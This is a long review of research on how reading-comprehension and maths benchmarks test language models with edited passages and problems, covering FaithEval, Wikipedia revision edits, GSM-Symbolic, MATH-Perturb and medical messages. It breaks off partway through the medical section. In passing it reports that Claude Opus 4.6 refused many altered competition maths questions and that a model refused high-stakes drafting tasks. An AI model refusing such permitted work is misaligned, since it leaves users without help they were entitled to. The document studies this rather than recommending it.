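The gain on FaithEval calls for more caution because the true answer is always scored as wrong in that test. A rule that can exclude the answer the model remembers therefore suits it unusually well. Without the rule, accuracy on FaithEval fell by 6.4 points. With FaithEval left out, the method still led its closest rival, but by only 1.6 points.

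### The right answer depends on the instruction

The same question about the same passage can have different reference answers depending on the task, so a test is fair only if the model has been told which task it is doing. A teacher who sets a reading exercise wants to know what the passage says about the floating branch, but someone who pastes an article into a chatbot and asks why branches float probably wants the real reason.

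| Test | Instruction about sources | Answer counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| FaithEval | Use only the information in the passage | The passage's |
| Lee and colleagues, standard | Answer using the passage | The passage's |
| Lee and colleagues, strict | Use only the passage, even if it contradicts what you know | The passage's |
| Luo and colleagues | None described | The true one |
| Jeripity Venkata | Either use only the document, or use your own knowledge | Depends on the instruction |

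FaithEval's instruction tells a model to ignore its memory, but doesn't say that the passage may be false. Lee and colleagues used a stricter wording that removes this ambiguity. It raised the average score by only 3.4 points on NQ-Swap and 1.2 on FaithEval, and hardly changed scores on ordinary passages. So for these small models, an unclear instruction explains little of the failure.

Reversing the instruction had a much larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to use only the document, they followed its false statement almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The two studies are compatible because both of Lee and colleagues' instructions directed models to the passage. The model that followed the false statement in 71% of cases showed a different kind of failure, since it used the document after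 being told not to. Some of those cases may be due to obscure questions whose answers the model didn't know.

Following an instruction to answer from the supplied text can be harmful. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They then asked nine models whether, given these studies, the treatment worked better than the alternative. The models could answer "uncertain", and did so more often when they saw the question without the studies. With the studies, they mostly accepted that heroin or a bowling ball had the reported effect. One model took "SIM card" to mean some flat, possibly absorbable material. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model's share of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points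 higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

Mo and colleagues don't count agreement with the studies as right or wrong, and they acknowledge that models should usually stick to the text they are given. A good reply could report what the studies say and add that the treatment is dangerous, but a multiple-choice score doesn't reflect the warning. Luo and colleagues therefore also gave models practical tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a document with a false claim, and examined the whole reply. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim more often than the other models did, while Claude Sonnet 5 was the most likely to refuse when the stakes were high.

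## Real edits from Wikipedia's revision history

Researchers or their programs made all the edits described so far, in order to test models. Wikipedia's volunteers edit paragraphs for their own reasons, and the site keeps the old versions. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used this record to test whether ordinary editing also misleads models. They replaced the paragraphs in nine reading tests with other versions from Wikipedia and asked the same questions.

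One SQuAD paragraph lists prominent business people who studied at the University of Chicago. The correct answer to a question about the Goldman Sachs chief executive among them is Jon Corzine. Another version of the paragraph lists nine more people, including two former chief operating officers of Goldman Sachs. Given that version, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B both answered with one of those two officers. The longer list's author had unintentionally written a distractor much like Jia and Liang's.

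### How the pipeline works

1. A program collects the full revision history of every Wikipedia article used in a test and compares each version with the one before. It keeps pairs of paragraphs that an editor modified, provided both versions are longer than 500 characters.
2. It looks for the test's own paragraphs among the older versions and takes the newer version of each. If a paragraph occurs in several pairs, the program picks one at random.
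3. It keeps a question only if all its reference answers still occur in the newer version. For an unanswerable question, the plausible wrong answers must still occur.
4. Each model answers the remaining questions twice, once with each version.

The third step checks that the answer's words appear in the passage, but not that the passage still supports the answer. In the invented ferry paragraph, changing 1920 to 1912 makes Peter Roe the right answer. Ada Lund's name still appears, so the question would pass this step with her as the wrong reference answer.

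The filter protects unanswerable questions even less. A paragraph about Jacksonville says the city suffered from urban sprawl after World War II, and the question asks what it suffered from after World War I. If an editor changed "II" to "I", the question would become answerable, but the filter would still keep it as unanswerable. In one real version, a vandal had tampered with the numeral, and two models that had correctly declined to answer switched to "rapid urban sprawl".

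### Small losses on ordinary edits, larger ones on selected edits

Wu and colleagues first tested sixteen networks of BERT's generation, each trained further on SQuAD. The edits hardly affected them, lowering F1 by a relative 0.2% to 1.0% on the original SQuAD and 0.4% to 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. The largest drop on any part of either test was 3.06%, for ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Ten of the sixteen networks scored slightly higher on the unanswerable questions after the edits, which may only mean that they had become slightly more likely to decline to answer.

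The researchers then built two "challenge sets" from these edits. They kept a question only if at least one of the older networks answered it correctly with one version of the paragraph and failed with the other. This left 234 questions from the original SQuAD and 442 from SQuAD 2.0. Larger models then answered these questions, and an answer counted as right if it contained a reference answer.

GPT-4o's score fell from 93.16% to 85.9% on the first set, a relative drop of 7.8%, and from 80.09% to 75.11% on the second. Several other models were evaluated on both the unselected test and the first challenge set, so comparing their scores shows the effect of the selection.

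| Relative change in score on the original SQuAD | All edits | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions | −1.0% | −11.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.9% | −8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4% | −15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.4% | −13.2% |
| Falcon 40B | −0.8% | −9.8% |

Mistral did slightly better on edited paragraphs overall but lost 13% on the selected ones. Taken alone, the right-hand column would give the false impression that Wikipedia edits regularly mislead these models.

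The search also exaggerates the losses through how it labels one version of a paragraph "original". It compares both directions and chooses the one that produces more failures. Suppose editors change 100 paragraphs, making a question harder for the models in five cases and easier in another five, so that the average score stays the same. The search would drop the 90 neutral edits and keep the five harmful ones. It would reverse the five helpful ones so that they also looked harmful, then discard any reversed pair whose new "original" isn't a SQuAD paragraph. Either way, helpful edits can't offset harmful ones as they do in the unselected test.

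The challenge sets are still informative about the larger models, which played no part in the selection. If the larger models struggled with quite different edits from the older networks, selecting the older networks' failures would have had little effect on the larger models' scores. So either the models share some weaknesses, or some of the edits are invalid and mislead everyone. The challenge sets don't measure how often an ordinary edit causes an error. The unselected results are a better guide to that, though a net change of 1% can hide many answers that went from right to wrong if others went from wrong to right. GPT-4o was the strongest model tested, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

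### Which edits caused failures

To find out what made an edit harmful, Wu and colleagues compared two groups of 210 edited paragraphs from SQuAD 2.0. In the first group, the edits had made at least one of the older networks fail. In the second, all of them still answered correctly. Annotators classified each edit by its apparent purpose, such as copy editing, adding content, updating a fact or vandalism.

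The mix of purposes was similar in both groups. Copy editing occurred in more than 40% of the failures, and the networks were misled both by edits meant to improve an article and by edits meant to damage it. The number of bytes changed was almost unrelated to whether the networks failed. For example, one editor moved the last sentence of a paragraph on construction projects to the top and reworded much of the rest, and all sixteen networks still answered correctly. Some edits helped. After an editor expanded a mention of cervical cancer into a list of seven kinds of cancer, BERT-base correctly declined to answer a question about something else in the paragraph, which it had previously got wrong.

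The location of the edit did matter. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unmodified in 34.5% of failures and 71.5% of successes. The odds that an editor had changed that sentence were almost five times as high for failures as for successes. This fits the idea that the networks match the wording of the question to the wording near the answer, as BiDAF seemed to do in 2017. But changes to the answer sentence are also the most likely to alter the right answer, so invalid edits would produce the same pattern. Changes elsewhere in a paragraph can also mislead a network, since the answer sentence was intact in a third of the failures.

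### Why the invalid edits cannot simply be subtracted

Two people answered the questions for the 210 failures, seeing only the edited paragraphs, and a third settled their disagreements. They gave the reference answer in 86% of cases. The other 14% can't simply be deducted from the models' losses, because it is a share of the questions on which an older network had failed, while GPT-4o's 6.2% relative drop on the second challenge set is a share of its own original score.

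In absolute numbers, GPT-4o answered 354 of the 442 questions correctly with the original paragraphs and 332 with the edited ones, a net loss of 22. If 14% of the questions were invalid, that would be about 62, nearly three times the net loss. GPT-4o may have been marked wrong on enough of these 62 to account for the entire loss. It may also have kept giving the reference answer to all of them, perhaps from memory, in which case the whole loss is real. To find out, someone would have to check the questions on which GPT-4o's answer changed.

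The 14% figure may not apply to the challenge set. The search favours edits that mislead many networks, which could raise the invalid share, as the similar filter in *Adversarial GLUE* probably did. On the other hand, the checkers never saw the original paragraphs, so some of the 14% may be mistakes they would have made without any edit.

### Harder questions and computed answers

Wu and colleagues then applied the pipeline to seven other tests, this time without selecting for failures, and ran thirteen open models on them.

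| Test | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 3.9% |
| HotpotQA, facts from more than one paragraph | 4.7% |
| TyDi QA, questions by people who didn't know the answer | 8.6% |
| AdversarialQA, three sets of questions written to defeat a reading system | 11.0% to 12.7% |
| DROP, counting, sorting and arithmetic | 22.2% |

AdversarialQA pairs SQuAD's own paragraphs with new questions. The edits come from the same articles, yet the losses are around ten times as large as on SQuAD, probably because of the questions. A hard question tends to depend on more of the passage, so an edit is more likely to mislead a model, but also more likely to remove something that any reader would need.

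The 22% on DROP is the paper's most striking number and has the weakest support. Many DROP answers can't be copied directly from the passage, so finding the answer's words there is weak evidence that the answer is still correct. Gardner and colleagues changed the right answer to one question from Bahia to Cadiz with an edit that left both names in the passage, so this filter would have accepted the edit as harmless.

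The filter also handles numerical answers poorly. Suppose a report of a football match describes two field goals and the question asks how many there were. If an editor adds a third, the correct answer becomes 3, but the filter keeps 2 as the reference answer if that figure appears anywhere else in the text, such as in "2nd quarter". If it doesn't, the filter removes the question, even if the edit was valid. Some of the surviving questions are therefore ones whose answer happens to match an unrelated number.

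The paper's appendices describe human checks of failures on SQuAD but not on DROP. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural edits significantly impair models' ability to reason about numbers and events, but a model would have scored lower for correctly counting three field goals. The relative drop in score varied widely between models, from 7.8% for Llama 3.2 3B to 43.2% for Llama 3.2 1B. Relative drops exaggerate changes in weak models, since a fall from 10% to 6% counts as 40%. The average comes from the February 2025 preprint and is best treated as provisional.

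### Passages that drift away from the training data

A model's training data may include an older version of a Wikipedia paragraph, and this alone could make questions about that version easier for the model to answer. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested this with eight open models whose training data is public. They collected many versions of each test paragraph and measured how closely each resembled the article's text in the training data. They left out any question that a model could answer correctly without a passage.

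Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar. OLMo 2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute, scored 71.1% on BoolQ with the most similar passages and 12.5% with passages whose similarity was between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 means the same meaning. The decline was much less steep on HotpotQA.

A score of 12.5% on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing at random, partly because of the test's design. The researchers left out questions that the model could answer unaided, which removed nearly half of BoolQ and left those on which its guess was wrong. The model could also reply "unanswerable", which counted as an error. A passage with a similarity of 0.1 has undergone more than a small edit and may no longer contain the evidence. The answers "true" and "false" can't be looked up in a passage, so for BoolQ the researchers inspected the set by hand and removed edited passages shorter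 than 56 characters.

Doctoral students answered samples from four of the datasets, and their accuracy did not consistently fall as similarity decreased. This suggests that lost evidence does not fully explain the models' results. Familiar text therefore probably helps these models, although the steepest declines overstate how much. The abstract of the published version is suitably careful, concluding that the evolution of text "may pose a significant challenge" to fully open models.

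### Paraphrasing the whole passage

The same team had earlier tried to produce realistic rewording by machine. In *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?* (2023), Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro translated every sentence of SQuAD paragraphs into one of twelve other languages and back into English. They kept a question only if its reference answers still occurred in the reworded paragraph.

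According to one paragraph, a Harvard professor died in 1803 and the university's president, Joseph Willard, died a year later, in 1804. In the retranslated version, Willard still died "a year later", but the date 1804 now refers to the dispute over the two men's successors. When asked for the year of Willard's death, RoBERTa-large correctly answered 1804 from the original paragraph but 1803 from the retranslated one. A human reader still answered 1804 from the retranslated version.

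The study's main result is that all six networks' scores fell by more than 41%, in relative terms, on a set of 158 questions. As with the Wikipedia edits, much of this drop came from how the questions were selected. The researchers built the set from RoBERTa-large's failures, so that network fell from 100 F1 to 14.9 by design. Before the selection, RoBERTa-large's drop was at most 5.3% for nine of the twelve languages, though it reached 20.1% for Hindi.

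Machine translation also damaged the passages far more than Wikipedia's editors did. It turned one "sideline reporter" into a "side EPOR". People answered the questions for 247 of RoBERTa-large's failures and could still find the right answer in only 66 (27%), compared with 86% for the Wikipedia edits. In 13 of those 66, the model's answer was also reasonable, such as "on the equator" for the location of Kenya, which left 53 fair examples.

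Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick the fair examples for the final set, and 69% of its picks were right when checked against human verdicts. At that rate, about 49 of the 158 questions would be unfair. ALBERT, the least affected network, answered 140 questions exactly right before the paraphrasing and 70 after it. Even if unfair questions accounted for 49 of those 70 losses, 21 would remain. The paraphrases therefore exposed a real weakness, but it was considerably smaller than 41%, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the networks' robustness.

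### Retraining on edited passages

In the 2025 study of Wikipedia edits, Wu and colleagues also added more than 5,000 edited passages to the SQuAD training data and retrained six of the older networks. The table gives F1 scores on the first challenge set before and after retraining.

| Network | Original passages | Edited passages | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 → 63.4 | 47.6 → 51.9 | 32.4% → 18.2% |
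| BERT-large | 83.7 → 80.1 | 70.2 → 67.5 | 16.1% → 15.8% |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.2 → 86.6 | 74.8 → 76.1 | 15.2% → 12.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 87.2 | 79.5 → 76.5 | 11.9% → 12.2% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.6 → 90.9 | 78.8 → 81.1 | 12.1% → 10.8% |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 → 91.8 | 78.5 → 81.5 | 15.2% → 11.2% |

DistilBERT's relative drop almost halved, but more than 60% of the narrowing between its scores on original and edited passages came from worse answers on the originals. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large scored lower on both versions. Results were better on the second challenge set, where all six networks gained between 1.5 and 4.5 points on edited passages.

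Some of these gains might have appeared without any edited training data, because the challenge sets consist of questions that these networks had answered wrongly. Retraining a network on the same data from a different random starting point also changes some of its answers, and on a set chosen for its failures, more answers will change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A fair comparison would need a second group of networks retrained without the edited data.

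Retraining on machine paraphrases brought similarly modest gains in the 2023 study. Four networks improved by 1.6 to 5.7 F1 points on the paraphrased set, while DistilBERT's score fell by 2.9 points.

The 2025 study also trained the networks on thirteen kinds of artificially damaged text, including text with deleted words, swapped letters and simulated scanning errors. This also helped the networks handle real Wikipedia edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. The gains from retraining therefore probably didn't come from learning specifically how people revise a paragraph.

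## Maths word problems with changed names, numbers and clauses

Wu and colleagues could check only that an answer's words still occurred in an edited Wikipedia passage, so some of their reference answers were wrong. Maths problems avoid this difficulty, because a program that changes the numbers can also calculate the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) produced thousands of new school maths problems this way and concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

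### How a problem becomes a template

The problems come from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 word problems that require only the four basic arithmetic operations. The researchers picked 100 at random from its test set. In each one, they marked the names and numbers that could vary, set a range for every number, and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number.

In one template, someone gets out x building blocks, y stuffed animals and z stacking rings for a young relative. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the number of toys to t. The solver must find how many balls were in the tube, which is t − x − y − z. The two instances below are invented to fit the template's ranges.

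| | Blocks (x) | Animals (y) | Rings (z) | All toys (t) | Balls (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Range in the template | 5–100 | 5–100 | 5–100 | 100–500 | 85–200 |
| Maria and her nephew | 40 | 25 | 15 | 170 | 90 |
| Tom and his cousin | 72 | 58 | 64 | 331 | 137 |

The researchers made 50 instances of each template and arranged them into 50 test sets, each with one version of each of the 100 problems. They read ten instances of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. They tested 25 models, giving them eight worked examples before each question and requiring them to reason step by step.

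### Three edits and their results in 2024

Changing the names in a word problem preserves its meaning, and changing the numbers alters the answer but not the method. A third edit adds a clause meant to have no effect on the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

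The table shows average scores, with the standard deviation across the 50 sets after the ± sign. Of the models tested, only the two o1 models had been trained to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 ± 2.9 | 18.0 ± 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 ± 3.0 | 22.3 ± 5.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 ± 2.9 | 18.6 ± 3.9 |
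| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 ± 1.9 | 63.1 ± 4.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 ± 1.6 | 66.0 ± 4.6 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 ± 1.8 | 77.4 ± 3.8 |

When only the names changed, a model's average score across the 50 sets was close to its score on the original problems. Changing the numbers usually lowered the average and made scores vary more between sets. When both changed, the gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, another small model. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores far more than either of the other edits, even for the strongest models.

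### The case for pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. They suspect that models instead find similar problems in their training data and copy the steps. Their best argument is based on changing only the names in a problem. This leaves every calculation the same, so harder arithmetic can't explain a different result. A model should solve either all the renamed versions or none, depending on whether it understands the problem, but Gemma 2 9B failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved.

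The irrelevant clauses seem to show the copying at work. Models tended to turn "smaller" into a subtraction and "discount" into a multiplication, whatever the context. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause should have made the method obvious, but it didn't rescue the models that were good at the ordinary problems. (Some weaker models did improve a lot.)

The Decoder quotes the senior author, Mehrdad Farajtabar, as finding "no evidence of formal reasoning" and predicting that larger models would be better pattern matchers but not necessarily better reasoners. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, called the study superb and pointed out that Jia and Liang had found the same vulnerability to distractors years earlier. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) still cites many studies as showing that models solve problems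 only by complex pattern matching.

### Whether the drops are larger than chance

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov replied in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published by a machine-learning conference. They argued that much of the variation was what chance would produce. If a model has probability p of solving each of N questions, the variance of its number of right answers is

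N × p × (1 − p)

If Gemma 2 9B had an independent 0.79 probability of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its scores across sets would be √(100 × 0.79 × 0.21), or about 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.0 points. The best and worst of 50 sets normally lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 13 points between them is unremarkable.

Mirzadeh and colleagues answered in a later version of their paper that an ideal reasoner has no such probability, because it either understands a given question or doesn't. They are right that the spread reveals inconsistency on individual problems, but the spread alone can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the method from one that knows it and occasionally slips.

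Ivanova and colleagues found that average scores on the new versions were significantly lower for only three of the 25 models and significantly higher for one. Two of those four results look like clerical errors in the original table, where Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B have the same scores on the new versions as their instruction-trained counterparts, despite very different scores on the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found significant drops for nearly every model they checked, but their test treated the score on 100 original questions as exact. They concede that the drops aren't significant under their critics' assumptions.

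A better test compares the versions of each problem directly, so that differences in difficulty between problems don't obscure the effect. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and compared their results this way. Eight showed a significant change, when about one would be expected by chance. So the drop is real for some of these models, but it isn't the general failure that the original paper described. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the irrelevant clause significantly lowered the scores of all 25 models.

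### Whether the new numbers make the arithmetic harder

In the toy template, the original total of 62 and answer of 14 both fall outside the permitted ranges, so every new version has bigger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in plain additions, then estimated how often each model would get all three sums in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the gap was only 0.8 points.

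Długosz and colleagues found that, across the 100 templates, the numbers in the new questions were larger overall. Once they allowed for this, the change in accuracy was no longer significant for four of the eight models they tested. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, showed no significant drop when it could write a short program to do the calculations, so its mistakes had apparently been in the arithmetic rather than the method.

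Arithmetic errors don't fully explain the drop in scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues extracted the equations from Gemma 2 9B's answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If an answer contains four equations, that difference would lower the score by a little over 2 points, but the model lost 8. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues found for the drops in Gemma 2 9B and the maths model Mathstral was that the models were repeating patterns from training. Even for these two, the drop was significant only when the worked examples were in their original form.

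Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened the problems. In one, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Adding a further price cut after 25 minutes lowers the answer to $24, and adding a discount on large bills as well lowers it to $18. Gemma 2 9B scored 79.1 with no added clauses, 68.1 with one and 41.8 with two. Ivanova and colleagues attribute such declines partly to the extra arithmetic, since each step is another chance to make a mistake. However, a constant error rate per step would make each successive loss smaller, and Gemma's losses grew, so the extra clauses were probably harder in themselves. They had little effect on o1-preview, which scored 92.7, 95.4 and 94.0.

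### Whether the added clause is really irrelevant

Some of the published examples show clearer mistakes than others. Subtracting the five small kiwis is a mistake because they still count as kiwis. o1-preview also made a mistake on a question that asks what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. It calculated last year's bill of $261.90 instead of this year's $291. But another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The reference answer ignores the donation, while both o1 models left out the donated items. A reader could reasonably wonder why the question includes the "if" clause if the donation doesn't affect the answer.

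Apple didn't release its clauses, so nobody outside the team can count how many are like this one. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to reconstruct the test. Guided by the paper's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 questions, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant. It accepted a remark that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls, but rejected a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total.

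Only 117 clauses passed. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which was not significantly different from zero. With all 945 clauses, the drop was almost the same as Apple had reported. The 2024 study also included GPT-4o, so the difference between the two results comes from the choice of clauses, not from newer models.

This is the most damaging reply to the original study, but it has a weakness. A model that tends to treat irrelevant details as relevant might also label them relevant when asked to judge, and the filter would then remove exactly the clauses that mislead models. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and accepted 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%, and the two agreed poorly. Reassuringly, the drop was still insignificant under Claude's more lenient standard. But no people judged the clauses, and with only 117 questions,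 a real loss of a few points could go undetected.

*Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) reports that irrelevant numbers lowered scores by at most 6% on GSM8K, but by an average of 26% in relative terms on another set of problems. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20% when school problems in Bangla contained two irrelevant details.

A simple way to remove the ambiguity is to warn the model that some details may not matter. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, found that an instruction to ignore irrelevant information reduced the loss of accuracy in an earlier test of this kind. Ivanova and colleagues proposed trying a similar warning with the clauses Apple added. If a model still subtracts the small kiwis after the warning, ambiguity is a much less likely explanation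 for the error.

### How people would do

A schoolchild's maths score could easily vary by about ten percent if only the names changed. Futurism's *Fake It Till You Make It* reports that Farajtabar asked whether it would, meaning the answer to be no. If a pupil had a 5% chance of making a careless mistake on each question, their scores over 50 tests of 100 questions each would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the best and worst would typically be about ten points apart.

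Neither side tested whether real pupils are that careless. Mirzadeh and colleagues assume that people with a pen and paper hardly ever get such simple sums wrong, while their critics assume that people make mistakes much as models do. Human scores would be most useful for the problems with irrelevant clauses. If pupils also left out the donated loaves, the reference answer would be at fault, but if nearly all of them counted 190 kiwis, the models would be wrong.

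### Harder problems and models that reason at length

By 2025 the best models got nearly all of GSM8K right, so researchers moved to competition problems. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a dataset drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students edited each problem in two ways, changing as little text as possible. A simple edit changes the answer but not the method, usually by altering a number. A hard edit also makes the original method fail.

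In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people, and ten of those ways give consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Only two of the six possible orders of each consecutive trio meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the hard version to the original problem and answered 1/12, a case of undersensitivity.

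| Accuracy | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Simple edits hardly affected the top three models, all of which reason at length. By early 2025, changing the numbers no longer had much effect on such models. The hard edits lowered their scores by 14 to 16 points, but those problems require more advanced mathematics, and there are no human scores to show how large a drop to expect. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's failures on problems where it had solved an easier version, and attributed about 40% to misusing a remembered method. That would amount to roughly 8% of all the hard problems, which is a real effect but smaller than the overall drop.

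Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested changes to names and numbers separately on harder problems, using all 1,051 from the Putnam competition for university students between 1938 and 2024. They gave the variables new names, including meaningless strings and misleading words such as "surfacearea" for a volume. The median loss across 18 models was about 2 points. They also had a language model rewrite each problem in a new setting while keeping the plan of the proof, and the median loss was about 10 points. OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5% and Grok 4 from 60.1% to 45.5%.

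Hao and colleagues interpret the larger loss as a sign that models cannot apply a plan in a new setting. Some of the loss may again be due to the rewritten problems being harder. In their example, the original answer is a neat ratio, (2/5)√5, while the rewritten problem leads to a cubic equation with a root near 1.552.

Renaming lowers average accuracy only slightly, but it changes the results on many individual problems. After renaming, the median model failed 40% of the problems it had previously solved, and it solved others it had previously failed. Hao and colleagues ran each model only once on each version, so some of these changes would probably have appeared even if they had asked the original questions twice.

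The strongest models can handle even bizarre changes to the text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered problems from AIME, another school competition, by reversing words or interleaving two problems, and told the model how each problem had been altered. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the questions, and the accuracy of five open models fell by up to 54% on average.

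### Memorised problems

GSM8K has been public since 2021, and copies of its test questions may have found their way into training data. A model that remembers an answer gets the original right whether or not it can solve the problem. Suppose it remembers a share m of the originals and can solve a share s of all problems, old or new. Then

score on originals = m + (1 − m) × s

score on new versions = s

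With m = 0.3 and s = 0.8, the model scores 86% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, a loss of 6 points even though its ability to solve problems hasn't changed. A drop from old questions to new ones could therefore reflect either memorisation of the old questions or fragility to the changes. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) reports a sharp drop on regenerated competition problems and attributes it to memorised material, but harder numbers could have the same effect.

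Researchers can rule out memory of the original problem as the cause of a difference in results by comparing new versions with each other. Remembering the original gives no advantage on one new version over another, so if a model solves one and fails another, the cause must be something else, such as a slip, bigger numbers or sensitivity to wording. The same reasoning applies to irrelevant clauses. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on new versions without such a clause and 63.1% on new versions with one, and memorised answers can't explain that gap.

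Comparing these edits can also help check whether a model has memorised answers. A memorised answer is still right when only the names change, but wrong when the numbers change. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell more when numbers changed than when names did, which is consistent with memorisation, though harder arithmetic would produce the same pattern.

MATH-Perturb offers a cleaner comparison, because model builders openly train on MATH's training portion but are supposed to keep its test portion out of training. The table shows accuracy before and after simple edits.

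| Model | Problems from the training portion | Problems from the test portion |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% → 7.3% | 5.2% → 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% → 61.0% | 64.4% → 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% → 57.3% | 67.0% → 60.0% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% → 93.3% | 94.8% → 97.4% |

MetaMath, a small model trained specifically for maths, had evidently memorised much of the training portion, since its advantage there disappeared when the numbers changed. GPT-4o shows the same pattern more weakly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by about the same amount on the training and test portions, which suggests that the model is fragile or that the new numbers made the problems harder, unless the test problems had leaked as well. o1-mini shows no sign of memorisation or fragility.

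New instances lose this advantage once they are published. Apple put its templates and 5,000 generated questions online in 2024, so a model trained since then may have seen them. Testers can avoid this by generating another batch after the model's release, which is easy with a template.

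## Medical questions and patient messages with small changes

Checking that a reworded patient message still calls for the same advice takes medical knowledge. A program can't do it the way it can recalculate the answer to a maths problem after changing the numbers. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages in ways they considered medically irrelevant, and the edits changed the advice of four language models.

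One message comes from a 51-year-old woman with melanoma who started two immunotherapy drugs a month ago. She has had a rash on her arms and legs for a few days and asks whether it is a side effect or something to worry about. In one edited version, she says she thinks she has a rash but isn't sure. Another version begins "Oh god", and a third is all in capitals.

### How the edits changed the advice

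The researchers used 61 cancer patient cases written by GPT-4 and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions. They had removed conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian cancer. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med each replied in the role of a doctor. Llama 3 8B then read each reply and recorded, yes or no, whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a resource such as a test or a referral.

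These models choose their words partly at random, so their advice can change even when the message doesn't. The study therefore subtracts that ordinary variation:

extra shift = share of answers that change after the edit − share that change when the model gets the original message again

The table shows the results for the question about managing at home, in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The last column includes only cases where a model switched to advising the patient to stay at home even though clinicians had recommended more care.

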